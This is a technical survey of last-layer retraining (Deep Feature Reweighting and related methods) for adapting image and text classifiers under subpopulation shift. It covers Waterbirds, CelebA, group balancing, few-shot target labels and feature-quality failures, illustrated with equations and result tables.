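# Last-layer retraining for few-shot adaptation under subpopulation shift

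## Group shifts and the setting of few labelled target examples

A neural-network classifier turns an input, such as a photograph, into a list of numbers, then applies a linear rule to those numbers to pick a label. Last-layer retraining adapts a trained classifier by keeping the first step fixed and fitting a new linear rule on labelled examples from the setting where people will use it. Researchers have studied the method largely as a remedy for subpopulation shift, in which the mix of groups, or of subtypes within a class, changes between training and use. The plentiful data used to train the network are called source data, and the data from the new setting are called target data. The method does well on common benchmarks with several hundred labelled target examples, but much less well with only a handful.

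Last-layer retraining addresses a problem that starts with patterns that hold in the source data by accident. In *Last Layer Re-Training Is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) cite networks that learned to detect pneumonia in chest X-rays partly from metal tokens specific to particular hospitals. Such a network can score well on X-rays from the hospitals that supplied its training data and badly on X-rays from hospitals with different tokens.

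Most work on the problem uses a cleaner, artificial example called Waterbirds, which Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, built from two existing photograph collections. They cut birds out of their original pictures and pasted them onto scenes of water (ocean or lake) or land (bamboo or broadleaf forest). The task is to say whether the bird is a waterbird or a landbird. In the training set 95% of the birds of each kind sit on the matching background, which gives four groups of very unequal size:

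| Group | Training images | Share | Accuracy of a rule that uses only the background |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landbirds on land | 3,498 | 73.0% | 100% |
| Landbirds on water | 184 | 3.8% | 0% |
| Waterbirds on land | 56 | 1.2% | 0% |
| Waterbirds on water | 1,057 | 22.0% | 100% |

(Kirichenko and colleagues print the same four sizes against the wrong groups, with 3,498 for waterbirds on water. The construction settles the matter: Sagawa and colleagues give waterbirds on land as the smallest group, with 56 images, and 184 is 5% of the 3,682 landbirds.)

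A group is the set of examples that share a label and an attribute, here a kind of bird and a kind of background. The bird's appearance is the core feature, which determines the label. The background is a spurious feature, which is only correlated with the label in the source data. Landbirds on water and waterbirds on land are the minority groups. They are rare, and their backgrounds suggest the wrong label.

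### What average accuracy hides

Ordinary training goes by the name of empirical risk minimisation, or ERM. It picks the network parameters $\theta$ that make the average loss over the $n$ training examples as small as possible, and it ignores groups. But the average has a group structure whether or not anyone looks at it:

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ell(\theta;x_i,y_i)=\sum_{g}\alpha_g\,L_g(\theta),$$

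where $\alpha_g$ is the share of group $g$ in the training data and $L_g$ is the average loss within that group. Waterbirds on land enter this sum with a weight of 1.2%.

Average accuracy has the same weights, so errors on the small groups barely affect it. A rule that used only the background would classify 4,555 of the 4,795 training images correctly, an average of 95.0%, but would misclassify every image in both minority groups. A rule that misclassified every waterbird on land but no other images would average 98.8%. Researchers therefore also report worst-group accuracy, which is the lowest accuracy in any single group.

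Real networks show the same pattern in milder form. Sagawa and colleagues trained a ResNet-50, a standard image network, on Waterbirds with ERM. It reached 97.3% average accuracy on test images and 60.0% in its worst group. If that group was the waterbirds on land, its errors lowered the average by less than half a percentage point. The network also had perfect training accuracy in every group, so checking training accuracy by group would not have revealed the failure, which appeared only on new images.

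Three other datasets come up repeatedly in this literature:

- CelebA is a collection of celebrity faces in which the label is hair colour (blond or dark), the spurious feature is gender, and the smallest group, blond men, supplies 1,387 of 162,770 training images.
- MultiCelebA, which Uselis and Oh (2025), in *Intermediate Layer Classifiers for OOD Generalization*, take from earlier work by Kim and colleagues on networks that learn several shortcuts at once, is a harder variant of CelebA with more than one spurious feature.
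- MultiNLI is a collection of sentence pairs to sort into entailment, contradiction or neither, where negation words such as "never" accompany contradiction in the source data and the smallest of six groups, entailment with negation, has 1,521 of 206,175 training examples.

In experiments by Sagawa and colleagues, models trained with ERM had an average accuracy of 94.8% on CelebA but a worst-group accuracy of 41.1%, which is below the 50% expected from guessing between the two hair colours at random. On MultiNLI, average accuracy was 82.5% and worst-group accuracy was 65.7%.

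### Changed proportions and unseen subtypes

Researchers use "subpopulation shift" for two situations that differ a good deal in difficulty. In Waterbirds and CelebA, the source data contain every group and only the proportions change. If $p_g$ is the distribution of examples within group $g$, the source and target distributions are two mixtures of the same ingredients:

$$p_S=\sum_g \alpha_g\,p_g,\qquad p_T=\sum_g \beta_g\,p_g.$$

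A waterbird on land looks the same in the source and target data, but such images are just more common in the target. The network was trained on at least a few examples of every group in the target data.

In the other situation, the target contains subtypes of a class that never appeared in training, so some $\beta_g$ is positive where $\alpha_g$ is zero. Santurkar, Tsipras and Mądry (2020), in *BREEDS*, built benchmarks for this case. Their example is a network that learned the class "dog" from poodles and terriers and then has to recognise a Dalmatian. They grouped the classes of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, into broader classes, and randomly split the original classes within each between source and target. The resulting tasks include Living-17, which has 17 broad classes of living things with four subtypes each, and Entity-30, which has 30 broad classes with eight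 subtypes each.

The labels mean the same thing in the source and target, and people handle the shift easily. In a simplified two-class version of the task on Living-17 and Entity-30, human annotators' accuracy on the target was within the margin of error of their accuracy on the source. Networks trained with ERM lost more than 30% in most cases. Reweighting the source data cannot add the missing Dalmatians, so a remedy that works on Waterbirds may not work here. Interpreting a result "under subpopulation shift" therefore requires knowing which of the two situations it comes from.

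### The network and its last layer

Uselis and Oh write a network with $L$ layers as a composition, $f=f_L\circ f_{L-1}\circ\dots\circ f_1$, in which the last layer $f_L$ is a linear classifier. It is convenient to gather everything before it into a single function, the feature extractor:

$$\phi(x)=(f_{L-1}\circ\dots\circ f_1)(x)\in\mathbb{R}^D,\qquad f(x)=W\phi(x)+b.$$

The vector $\phi(x)$ holds the last-layer features, which are the inputs to the network's final linear layer. Many papers call them penultimate-layer features, after the layer that outputs them. The matrix $W$ has one row per class, and the network predicts the class with the highest score. In a ResNet-50, $D$ is 2,048, so for a two-class task $W$ and $b$ together have 4,098 parameters, compared with more than twenty million in the earlier layers.

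Last-layer retraining freezes $\phi$, discards $W$ and $b$, and fits new ones. Its best-known form is Deep Feature Reweighting (DFR), in which Kirichenko and colleagues fit the new layer on held-out examples drawn equally from every group. A linear classifier fitted on the output of any frozen layer, including earlier ones, is called a linear probe. Last-layer retraining is therefore a linear probe on the layer just before the original classifier.

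Studies differ in where $\phi$ comes from. Kirichenko and colleagues start from a network trained on ImageNet and train all of it further on the source data, so the features have already adapted to birds and backgrounds, and to whatever shortcut works on the source data. Other researchers use a large general-purpose network without training any of its layers on the source data. Both practices count as retraining the last layer, although the features that reach it can be quite different.

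### A handful of target labels

The few-shot setting has a large labelled source set of $n$ examples and a far smaller labelled target set of $m$ examples. The method may use both sets and is tested on other examples from the target distribution. Chen, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Project and Probe*, motivate this setting with the example of a hospital that can label only a few new scans and whose imaging software differs slightly from the software that produced the source data. They argue that some target labels are necessary in such cases because no single fixed classifier can do well on every possible target distribution.

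The usual unit is $k$-shot, meaning $k$ labelled target examples per class. Chen and colleagues draw between 2 and 128 per class for Waterbirds and CelebA, and 1, 2 or 5 for Living-17. *Few-shot Adaptation to Distribution Shifts By Mixing Source and Target Embeddings* (Xue, Payani and colleagues, 2023) uses 2 to 32 per class, and defines the setting to include new domains, such as images from a new place, as well as changed group proportions. Uselis and Oh instead keep a fraction of a group-balanced held-out set. On Waterbirds this set has roughly 500 images, so their smallest fractions, 3% and below, come to about 15 images or fewer.

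Because $k$ counts examples per class rather than per group, a small sample can easily miss a group. Suppose the target contains the four Waterbirds groups in equal numbers and someone labels two random images of each kind of bird. The two waterbirds share a background half the time, and so do the two landbirds, so three quarters of such samples lack at least one group.

Researchers also choose the make-up of the target, which may be group-balanced (equal numbers from each group), minority-only (only examples where the spurious feature misleads), or natural (whatever mix the new setting supplies). Chen and colleagues test on versions of Waterbirds and CelebA that are balanced, minority-only, or limited to examples where the spurious feature points to the correct label, and they report average accuracy on each. Uselis and Oh draw their few labels from balanced data and report worst-group accuracy.

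These numbers are not comparable, even for the same classifier. Suppose a classifier is right on 99% of landbirds on land, 80% of landbirds on water, 60% of waterbirds on land and 95% of waterbirds on water. Its accuracy is 96.9% when the groups are weighted by their training proportions, as Sagawa and colleagues weight their test averages on Waterbirds. It is 83.5% on a balanced target and 70% on a target with equal numbers of the two minority groups. Its worst-group accuracy is 60%. So a method with a reported accuracy of 83% in one study may be no better than a method with a reported accuracy of 60% in another.

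### Representation error and estimation error

When a retrained last layer does badly on the target, there are two quite different things that might be wrong. The features may lack what the task needs, or they may contain it and the labels may be too few to find it. Write $L_T(w)$ for the target error of a linear classifier $w$ on the frozen features, $w^*$ for the linear classifier that makes this error as small as possible, and $\hat w$ for the one actually fitted on $m$ target examples. Adding and subtracting $L_T(w^*)$ gives

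$$L_T(\hat w)=L_T(w^*)+\big[L_T(\hat w)-L_T(w^*)\big].$$

$L_T(w^*)$ is the representation error, the error of the best linear classifier on the given features. The bracketed term is the estimation error, the extra error from having too few labels to find that classifier. If a study measures worst-group accuracy, $L_T$ is the error in the worst group and $w^*$ is the classifier that minimizes that error.

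A toy version of Waterbirds shows the difference between representation error and estimation error. Each image has two features, one for the bird and one for the background, each $+1$ for water and $-1$ for land, and the target is group-balanced. A classifier that uses only the bird feature makes no mistakes, so the representation error is zero. If we label two random target images of each kind of bird, there is a 1 in 16 chance that all four birds are on matching backgrounds. In that case, a classifier that uses only the background also fits the labels perfectly, but it is wrong on half the target. This is all estimation error, and more labels would remove it. If the feature extractor had instead discarded the bird feature, no linear classifier could exceed 50% accuracy on this target, however many labels were available.

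Representation error is relative to linear classifiers, so features count as "lacking" information about the bird if a linear classifier cannot use it, even if a more flexible one could.

Chen and colleagues make a closely related split in their theory, between what they call bias and variance. Their method restricts the classifier to a few directions in feature space. Their bias is the extra error of the best classifier within those directions, compared with the best linear classifier on all the features. Their variance is the further error that comes from having only a small target sample. Neither term includes the error of the best unrestricted linear classifier, so their bias can be zero even when the original features are poor.

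The representation error cannot be observed directly, because finding $w^*$ exactly would take unlimited target labels. Researchers can approximate it with the error of a classifier fitted on as many target labels as the dataset offers. Uselis and Oh use the whole held-out set to compare how much usable information different layers hold, and Chen and colleagues approximate bias by the error at their largest target sample in an experiment on synthetic data. The approximation is rough on Waterbirds, because about 500 balanced images are not many for fitting a classifier on 2,048 features. Part of the remaining error is probably still estimation error, so the features may be somewhat better than this error suggests.

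## How the last layer is retrained, and what it achieves with hundreds of labels

Most later studies of last-layer retraining start from DFR, in which Kirichenko and colleagues fit the new layer by logistic regression. Once the features are stored, this takes minutes on a single GPU, even with 1.2 million images.

### The steps of Deep Feature Reweighting

Each benchmark comes with a validation set, a collection of labelled examples kept apart from the training data. DFR uses it as follows:

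1. Train a network on the source data with ERM. For images this is a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet. For text it is BERT, a language model pretrained on books and Wikipedia.
2. Run the validation examples through the frozen network and store their last-layer features $\phi(x)$.
3. Standardise the features, so that each has mean 0 and standard deviation 1 on the data used for the fit.
4. Keep every validation example from the smallest group, and draw the same number at random from each of the other groups.
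5. Fit a logistic regression with an L1 penalty on this balanced subset.
6. Repeat steps 4 and 5 ten times with new random draws, and average the ten sets of weights.

For two classes, write $z_i$ for the standardised features of example $i$, $y_i\in\{-1,+1\}$ for its label and $S_r$ for the $r$-th balanced subset. The fit and the average are then

$$(\hat w_r,\hat b_r)=\arg\min_{w,b}\;\|w\|_1+C\sum_{i\in S_r}\log\!\big(1+e^{-y_i(w^\top z_i+b)}\big),\qquad (\hat w,\hat b)=\frac{1}{10}\sum_{r=1}^{10}(\hat w_r,\hat b_r).$$

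The L1 penalty, $\|w\|_1$, is the sum of the absolute values of the weights. It pushes the weights of unhelpful features to exactly zero. The constant $C$ sets how much fitting the labels counts relative to the penalty, so a small $C$ means a strong penalty. Kirichenko and colleagues tune only $C$, trying seven values between 0.01 and 1. They fit the classifier on half of the validation set, pick the value with the best worst-group accuracy on the other half, and refit on the whole set. Because the classifier is linear, averaging the ten sets of weights is the same as averaging the ten classifiers' scores.

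A single fit on Waterbirds or CelebA uses hundreds of labels, but the full procedure uses more. *Towards Last-layer Retraining for Group Robustness with Fewer Annotations* (LaBonte, Muthukumar and Kumar, 2023) lists 467 landbirds on land, 466 landbirds on water and 133 waterbirds on each background in the Waterbirds validation set, so a balanced subset has 4 × 133 = 532 images. In the CelebA validation set, the smallest group is 182 blond men, so a balanced subset has 728 faces. The full procedure draws ten such subsets, each with the whole of the smallest group and a new sample of the larger ones. Together they use nearly all of the 1,199 Waterbirds validation images and roughly 4,900 of the 19,867 CelebA ones. Finding the 182 blond men also requires labelling hair colour and gender for all 19,867 faces.

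### Why refitting one layer can be enough

DFR can only work if the frozen features already contain the core feature. To test this on Waterbirds, Kirichenko and colleagues made a second version of the images with each bird on a plain grey background. They trained networks with ERM on several variants of the data and measured worst-group accuracy on both versions of the test images:

| Training images | Ordinary test images | Birds on grey |
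|---|---|---|
| Half of the birds on a matching background | 91.9% | 94.7% |
| 95% on a matching background (standard Waterbirds) | 73.8% | 93.7% |
| All on a matching background (no minority groups) | 38.4% | 94.0% |
| Birds on grey only | 75.2% | 95.5% |

The network in the third row misclassifies most of the images in its worst group, yet with the background removed it recognises birds almost as well as a network trained on images without backgrounds. The result also holds when the task is to name the background and the bird is the spurious feature. In that case, a network trained at 95% correlation reaches 77.4% in its worst group on ordinary images and 93.1% on backgrounds alone.

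A low worst-group accuracy does not by itself prove that a network relies on a shortcut. The network in the last row was trained only on grey images, so it cannot have learned any link between birds and backgrounds. Its worst-group accuracy on ordinary images is still just 75.2%, probably because natural backgrounds are unfamiliar to it.

Kirichenko and colleagues also looked at the logits, the scores that the last layer assigns to each class. On Waterbirds the logit for a full image is close to the sum of two others:

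$$s(\text{bird on background})\approx s(\text{bird alone})+s(\text{background alone}).$$

Suppose a positive score means "waterbird", and in one image the waterbird contributes +2 and the land background −3. The total is −1, so the network predicts "landbird". If a new last layer halved the background's contribution, the total would be +0.5 and the prediction would be correct. Refitting the linear layer can do this as long as the two contributions lie along different directions in feature space. The evidence that contributions add in this way comes from the composite images of Waterbirds, so photographs in which object and scene interact may not decompose as neatly.

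Blanking out part of an image is also an imperfect test, since the blank area can act as a cue. Fitting a new linear classifier on the features is a more direct test. Kirichenko and colleagues tried this on ColorMNIST, a set of handwritten digits in which colour correlates with class. When 95% of the training digits had their class's usual colour, worst-group accuracy was 40.8% with ERM and 91.6% after refitting. When 99.5% did, refitting raised it from 0.0% to 80.4%. A network trained without any colour correlation reached 94.5%, so networks still mostly learn the core feature even when the shortcut is very strong, though the features get worse as the shortcut gets stronger.

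### Accuracy before and after

The main comparison tests DFR against ERM and Group DRO on Waterbirds, CelebA, MultiNLI and CivilComments. In CivilComments, the task is to classify online comments as toxic or non-toxic, and the spurious feature is the mention of a group such as women, Muslims or black people. Sagawa and colleagues built Waterbirds for Group DRO, which trains the entire network and gives extra weight to whichever groups currently have the highest loss. This requires a group label for every training example. Each cell in the table gives worst-group accuracy, then average accuracy weighted by each group's share of the training data.

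| Dataset | ERM | DFR | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 74.9% / 98.1% | 92.9% / 94.2% | 91.4% / 93.5% |
| CelebA | 46.9% / 95.3% | 88.3% / 91.3% | 88.9% / 92.9% |
| MultiNLI | 65.9% / 82.8% | 74.7% / 82.1% | 77.7% / 81.4% |
| CivilComments | 55.6% / 92.1% | 70.1% / 87.2% | 69.9% / 88.9% |

DFR raises worst-group accuracy by between 9 and 41 percentage points. It roughly matches Group DRO on three of the datasets and trails by 3 points on MultiNLI, without changing the features and using group labels only on the validation set. The comparison is not quite even, because DFR fits weights on the validation set and Group DRO uses it only for tuning. But a practitioner with group labels for a validation set can use them either way, and Kirichenko and colleagues argue that fitting weights is the better use.

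Average accuracy falls by about 4 or 5 points on every dataset except MultiNLI. Some loss is expected when a classifier gives less weight to a feature that usually predicts the correct label in the source data.

The ERM figure for Waterbirds is well above the 60.0% that Sagawa and colleagues measured with the same architecture. Worst-group accuracy is sensitive to training details under ERM, but seems much less so after DFR. Kirichenko and colleagues trained the Waterbirds network with eight combinations of learning rate, weight decay, batch size and data augmentation. Worst-group accuracy ranged from 24.1% to 76.5% under ERM and from 88.0% to 93.1% after DFR. Pretraining still matters, since a network trained on Waterbirds without ImageNet pretraining reached only 53.9% after DFR.

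Results outside the standard benchmarks are less favourable. In *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023) found that on medical data DFR can raise worst-group accuracy but leaves the classifier susceptible to spurious correlations. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) reports that DFR performs substantially worse on coloured digits when the examples within a group change between training and use. Balancing the groups does not correct this kind of shift.

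### Networks trained without minority examples, and reused training data

A natural suspicion is that the network learns the core feature from the few minority examples in its training data. Kirichenko and colleagues tested this by deleting the minority groups before training. They then fitted the last layer on a balanced subset of the original training set, with the deleted examples put back. For comparison, they fitted the last layer on the same kind of subset with a network that had trained on everything. The table gives worst-group accuracy:

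| Dataset | Trained without minority groups, no refit | Trained without minority groups, refit on training set | Trained on everything, refit on training set | Trained on everything, refit on validation set (standard DFR) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 31.9% | 89.9% | 90.2% | 92.9% |
| CelebA | 21.7% | 89.0% | 80.7% | 88.3% |
| MultiNLI | 66.0% | 73.0% | 71.5% | 74.7% |
| CivilComments | 8.4% | 66.5% | 58.0% | 70.1% |

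On CivilComments, deleting the minority groups left only toxic comments that mention an identity and non-toxic comments that do not. ERM then scored 8.4%, while a new last layer trained on the same features scored 66.5%. So, at least on these four datasets, the network can learn usable core features without minority examples, although the last layer needs them.

The two middle columns differ in whether the network had already trained on the minority examples used to retrain the last layer. On CelebA and CivilComments, reusing examples it had trained on lowers the score by more than 8 points. Kirichenko and colleagues explain that a network's features for minority examples it has trained on differ from its features for new examples of the same group, so a last layer fitted to the old examples is slightly wrong for new ones.

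They illustrate the effect with a plot of Waterbirds features, and they blame it for the gap between 90.2% and 92.9% on that dataset. The table does not really support this, because the run whose minority examples were new to the network did no better, at 89.9%. Both runs used few labels. The smallest group in the Waterbirds training set has 56 images, so a balanced subset has 224, compared with 532 from the validation set. Having fewer labels explains the gap at least as well as reusing examples the network had already seen. It would also fit the training set's small advantage on CelebA, where the training set supplies 1,387 blond men and the validation set only 182.

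LaBonte and colleagues found that a version of the method that balances classes but not groups also needs fresh data. Refitting the last layer on data the network had already trained on barely changed worst-group accuracy on any of the four datasets (66.9% against 66.3% on CelebA, for example). Refitting on held-out data raised it to 73.0% on CelebA and from 60.2% to 77.9% on CivilComments.

### The penalty and the averaging

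Each Waterbirds fit estimates 2,048 weights from 532 examples. When there are more features than examples, many different linear classifiers usually fit the labels perfectly, including some that rely on chance patterns in those images. The penalty determines which of them is selected. Kirichenko and colleagues measured 92.9% on Waterbirds with the penalty and 87.7% without it, and 88.3% and 86.0% on CelebA. The features and labels were the same in both cases, so the 5-point difference on Waterbirds is all estimation error.

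The penalty may not have to be L1. LaBonte and colleagues instead used a fixed penalty on the squared weights, which shrinks weights without setting them to zero, and reached 92.4% on Waterbirds and 87.0% on CelebA. They observed similar performance with either penalty, so the method seems to need some restraint on the weights, but not a sparse solution in particular.

Averaging helps for a related reason. On CelebA, a single fit gives about 85% worst-group accuracy and the average of three gives 88.6%. Averaging more than three makes little difference. Every fit uses the same 182 blond men but a different draw of the other 546 faces. Averaging therefore reduces the noise from the choice of majority examples, which are plentiful, but not the noise from having only 182 blond men.

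Kirichenko and colleagues also tried refitting earlier layers on the same balanced data, which gave no improvement over refitting the last one.

### How much group balance is needed

Group labels are often hard to obtain, because someone must know the spurious feature in advance and mark it on each example. LaBonte and colleagues tested how well last-layer retraining works without them. They refit the last layer on half of each validation set, sampling examples without balancing, with equal probability for each class, or with equal probability for each group. Balancing by class needs no group labels. The first row of the table is a baseline with no refit, which uses ordinary class-balanced training on the training and held-out data combined.

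| Method | Waterbirds | CelebA | CivilComments | MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM with balanced classes, no refit | 81.9% | 67.2% | 61.4% | 69.2% |
| Refit, data as they come | 88.0% | 41.9% | 57.6% | 64.6% |
| Refit, balanced by class | 92.6% | 73.7% | 80.4% | 64.7% |
| Refit, balanced by group | 92.4% | 87.0% | 81.8% | 70.8% |

(The CivilComments figures are higher than those of Kirichenko and colleagues partly because LaBonte and colleagues merge all identities into one attribute, which gives four groups, where Kirichenko and colleagues take the minimum over sixteen.)

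The pattern follows from the make-up of the validation sets. In Waterbirds, each kind of bird already appears equally often on land and water, so balancing the classes also balances the groups. MultiNLI already has equal classes, so balancing them changes nothing. In CelebA, only 6% of the blond people in the validation set are men. Class balancing makes blond people as common as dark-haired ones but doesn't change that share, and the refit is 13 points short of the group-balanced one.

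In a second experiment they varied the number of worst-group examples directly, keeping the total fixed. The balanced CelebA set for this test had 92 faces per group. As they removed blond men they added blond women:

- With all 92 blond men, worst-group accuracy was 88.7%.
- With 23 it was 78.2%.
- With about 2 it was 61.1%, still above the 44.1% of ERM.

However, refitting can do harm if the sample misses a group. On Waterbirds, the refitting set contained no minority examples at the lowest settings, and worst-group accuracy fell to 53.5%, 19 points below ERM.

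In the paper's table, the first quarter of the worst-group data brought 56% of the total gain over ERM, averaged over the four datasets. The paper's text gives 67%, which is the table's average for 37.5% of the data. The early examples from a rare group help the most on average, but the first quarter's share of the gain ranged from 95% on CivilComments to 7% on Waterbirds.

### Why an imbalanced held-out set sometimes seemed to help

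LaBonte and colleagues split the training set at random, trained the network on 95% of it, and refitted the last layer on the other 5%, using balanced classes in both stages and no group labels. Compared with ERM on the whole training set, this raised worst-group accuracy from 66.3% to 74.1% on CelebA and from 60.2% to 80.7% on CivilComments, but made no difference on Waterbirds and lowered it by 3 points on MultiNLI. The gains were hard to explain because both parts of a random split have the same group imbalance. LaBonte and colleagues called them a "free lunch" and left their cause an open question.

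*On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining* (Hill, LaBonte and colleagues, 2025) investigates the cause. Its first hypothesis, which failed, had two parts. The first was neural collapse, in which long training pulls the features of all training examples in a class towards a single point, the class mean. Majority groups would dominate that mean, so ERM would learn a biased classifier. Held-out examples do not collapse in this way, so a refit on them would have more informative features. The second part was the known tendency of gradient descent on logistic regression to approach the maximum-margin classifier, which leaves the widest gap between the classes and, under some conditions, also has the best worst-group accuracy.

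To measure collapse they used

$$\mathcal{NC}_1=\frac{1}{|\mathcal Y|}\,\mathrm{tr}\big(\Sigma_A\Sigma_R^{\dagger}\big),$$

where $|\mathcal Y|$ is the number of classes, $\Sigma_A$ is the covariance of the features within classes, $\Sigma_R$ is the covariance of the class means, and $\dagger$ denotes the pseudo-inverse. The measure goes to zero as classes collapse. On all four benchmarks it dropped in the first few epochs and then stayed roughly level, even after more than three times the usual amount of training. Its values on training and held-out data were within a factor of ten of each other. The second part did no better. After ten times the usual number of steps the refitted layer had still not reached the maximum-margin solution, and a group's smallest margin was a poor predictor of its test accuracy, with correlations of about 0.3 on Waterbirds and near zero on CivilComments.

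Their second, simpler explanation is that refitting helps when the held-out data are better balanced across groups than the training data. They varied the ratio of minority to majority examples separately for the two stages, using five values from 0.05 to 1, and kept the amount of data in each stage constant. For a fair comparison, the ERM baseline also trained on the held-out examples. Refitting clearly outperformed ERM only when the held-out ratio was higher than the training ratio, and it hurt performance when the held-out ratio was lower. Refitting at a given ratio gave results close to those of ERM trained at that ratio. The results were similar with a Swin Transformer, a more recent type of image network, on Waterbirds and CelebA.

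This is to be expected from the decomposition of the average loss into groups. A refit on data with the same group shares $\alpha_g$ minimises an estimate of the same sum $\sum_g\alpha_g L_g$ that ERM minimised, so it should weight the features similarly. Using a balanced subset replaces every $\alpha_g$ with the same number, which changes the best weights.

The apparent free improvement from refitting therefore comes from a weak baseline. LaBonte and colleagues balanced the classes during ERM by drawing rare-class examples more often. On CelebA and CivilComments, this makes worst-group accuracy fall as the full network trains. A linear refit on frozen features avoids this instability and recovers the lost accuracy. When Hill and colleagues left out class balancing in both stages, refitting was either worse than ERM or within one standard deviation of it on all four datasets.

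The explanation fits some datasets better than others. The correlation between ERM and refitted accuracy across ratios is above 0.99 on CivilComments, but on CelebA it drops to 0.35 at one of the five settings. On MultiNLI, accuracy declines as the groups approach equal size. A few combinations of balancing methods on CelebA and CivilComments beat every version of ERM by more than a standard deviation. Hill and colleagues suggest these gains may depend on the specific examples in the held-out set. Still, it seems fairly safe to conclude that last-layer retraining can use better-balanced data with little compute, and that held-out data with the old imbalance is unlikely to help much.

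### Discarding examples or weighting them

DFR balances the groups by discarding data, which seems wasteful when labels are scarce. An alternative is to keep all the data and give rare examples a larger weight in the loss. The weight is usually the ratio of the class sizes, so a class with a quarter as many examples as the other gets four times the weight.

Stromberg, Thrampoulidis and Sankar (2025), in *Thumb on the Scale*, show that this ratio is too small when features and examples are similar in number. They analyse two classes with normally distributed features and a squared loss. Let $\pi_+$ and $\pi_-$ be the shares of the rare and the common class, and let $\delta=d/n$ be the number of features per example. The weight that equalises the two classes' errors is

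$$\tilde\rho=\frac{\pi_-}{\pi_+}+\left(\frac{\pi_-}{\pi_+}-1\right)\frac{\delta}{2\pi_+-\delta},\qquad \delta<2\pi_+.$$

For a rare class with a 20% share and one feature for every five examples ($\delta=0.2$), the usual weight is 4 and the formula gives 7. If each class mean is two standard deviations from the midpoint, the error formulas give a worst-class error of 5.5% with the weight of 7 and 9.1% with subsampling. With unlimited data, both methods would reach 2.3%. Subsampling does worse because it keeps only 40% of the examples, which raises the number of features per example from 0.2 to 0.5. If $\delta$ exceeds $2\pi_+$, twice the rare class's share, no weight can equalise the errors and the rare class always has the higher error.

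The theory is about classes rather than groups and does not directly cover the Waterbirds fits. Even with all 1,199 validation images, there would be 1.7 features per example, well beyond the formula's range. Stromberg and colleagues get around this on real images by using an effective number of dimensions smaller than the nominal one.

Experiments disagree on how much group-balanced subsets improve on group-balanced sampling. On CelebA, Kirichenko and colleagues measured 67.7% when they sampled from all the validation data with equal probability for each group, and 88.3% with DFR's balanced subsets. But the first run also lacked DFR's penalty selection and averaging, so the gap can't be attributed to subsampling alone. LaBonte and colleagues, who changed only the balancing method, found 87.0% for balanced sampling and 88.1% for balanced subsets. Hill and colleagues, who used no penalty,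 again found subsets clearly better on CelebA. A suitable penalty may make the choice unimportant at this number of labels, but none of the three teams tested that directly.

### Choosing which examples to label

The group-balanced refits above all require knowing the groups. LaBonte and colleagues also propose selective last-layer finetuning (SELF), which needs far fewer labels. It compares the ERM network with a copy saved early in training, finds the held-out examples on which their predictions differ most, and needs class labels only for those. It then adjusts the existing last layer on these examples, rather than fitting a new one from scratch, to avoid overfitting such a small set.

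With 20, 100 or 500 requested labels, SELF reached 93.0% on Waterbirds, 83.9% on CelebA, 79.1% on CivilComments and 70.7% on MultiNLI, all within about 3 points of the paper's own group-balanced refit. Random selection also did surprisingly well, reaching 91.1% on Waterbirds and 80.2% on CelebA, though the CelebA result varied by more than 6 points between runs.

The CelebA results suggest that group balance doesn't explain all of SELF's gains. Only about 2% of the examples SELF selected were blond men, compared with 1% of the held-out set and the 25% that balance would require. Yet SELF beat the class-balanced refit on the whole held-out half by 10 points. Starting from the existing weights probably accounts for part of this gain, since it keeps a small sample from moving the classifier very far.

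The figure of "as few as 20 labels" also excludes the labels used for tuning. LaBonte and colleagues chose the number of labels, the learning rate and the early checkpoint by worst-group accuracy on the other half of the validation set, which has group labels. For Waterbirds, that half contains about 600 images, more than the set used to retrain the last layer. They report that SELF still performs well with 1% of this tuning set, or 6 images for Waterbirds. Accuracy generally rose with the number of requested labels, except on MultiNLI.

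## Failures that more target labels do not cure

Even with several hundred balanced labels, a retrained last layer makes errors, and some of them come from the features. If a linear classifier fitted on plentiful, group-balanced target data still fails, the features are the main cause, and more labels will not help much.

Whether labels are plentiful depends on the number of features. The Waterbirds refits have fewer labels than features, so a low score there could come from too few labels or from poor features. Refitting the last layer on two feature extractors with the same labels can help distinguish these causes. If both extractors supply the same number of features, a large difference in accuracy probably comes from feature quality. Even when last-layer retraining fails, earlier layers may still hold the needed information, since Uselis and Oh find that they are often more useful on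 shifted data.

### Shortcuts that always work

The clearest failure comes from Dominoes, a set of artificial images. The top half of each image is a handwritten 0 or 1, the spurious feature. The bottom half is the core feature, and Kirichenko and colleagues used three versions of it: a handwritten 7 or 9, a coat or dress, and a car or truck. They trained a small network, a ResNet-20, from scratch on images in which the top digit matched the label 95%, 99% or 100% of the time, then refitted the last layer on balanced images.

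At 95% and 99%, refitting recovered the core feature almost as well as training on images without the digit. At 100%, worst-group accuracy before refitting was 0% in all three versions, and the improvement from refitting depended on the core feature. Accuracy rose to about 99% for the 7s and 9s, but cars and trucks remained hard to tell apart.

A control experiment shows how little the network had learned about vehicles. Kirichenko and colleagues trained another network on only the top halves of the images, which contain no vehicles, and then refitted its last layer on the full images. This network classified cars and trucks with 61.4% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. The network trained on full images at 100% correlation did about equally well. A shortage of labels is unlikely to explain the low accuracy, because the refit used roughly 2,000 images and a standard ResNet-20 has only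 64 last-layer features.

The same control reached 92.1% on coats and dresses. High accuracy after a refit therefore doesn't show that the network learned the core feature from the source data. Features learned for another purpose may be enough if the core feature is easy.

The logistic loss suggests why the last 1% matters so much. For a label $y\in\{-1,+1\}$ and a score $s=w^\top\phi+b$, the gradient with respect to the features is

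$$\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial \phi}=-\frac{y\,w}{1+e^{ys}}.$$

Suppose the digit alone gives $ys=5$ on a matching image and $ys=-5$ on a mismatched one. The gradient from the mismatched image is then $e^5\approx148$ times as large. At 99% correlation there are 99 matching images for each mismatched one, so the mismatched images contribute more in total. At 100% there are no mismatched images, so once the digit fits the labels, almost no gradient is left to build features for vehicles.

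Accuracy declines more gradually on ColorMNIST, the coloured-digit dataset from the previous section. After refitting, worst-group accuracy was 93.8% when 80% of the training digits had their class's usual colour, 92.6% at 90%, and 77.3% at 100%. The refitting data had the same size and make-up each time, so the 16.5-point drop between 80% and 100% reflects worse features.

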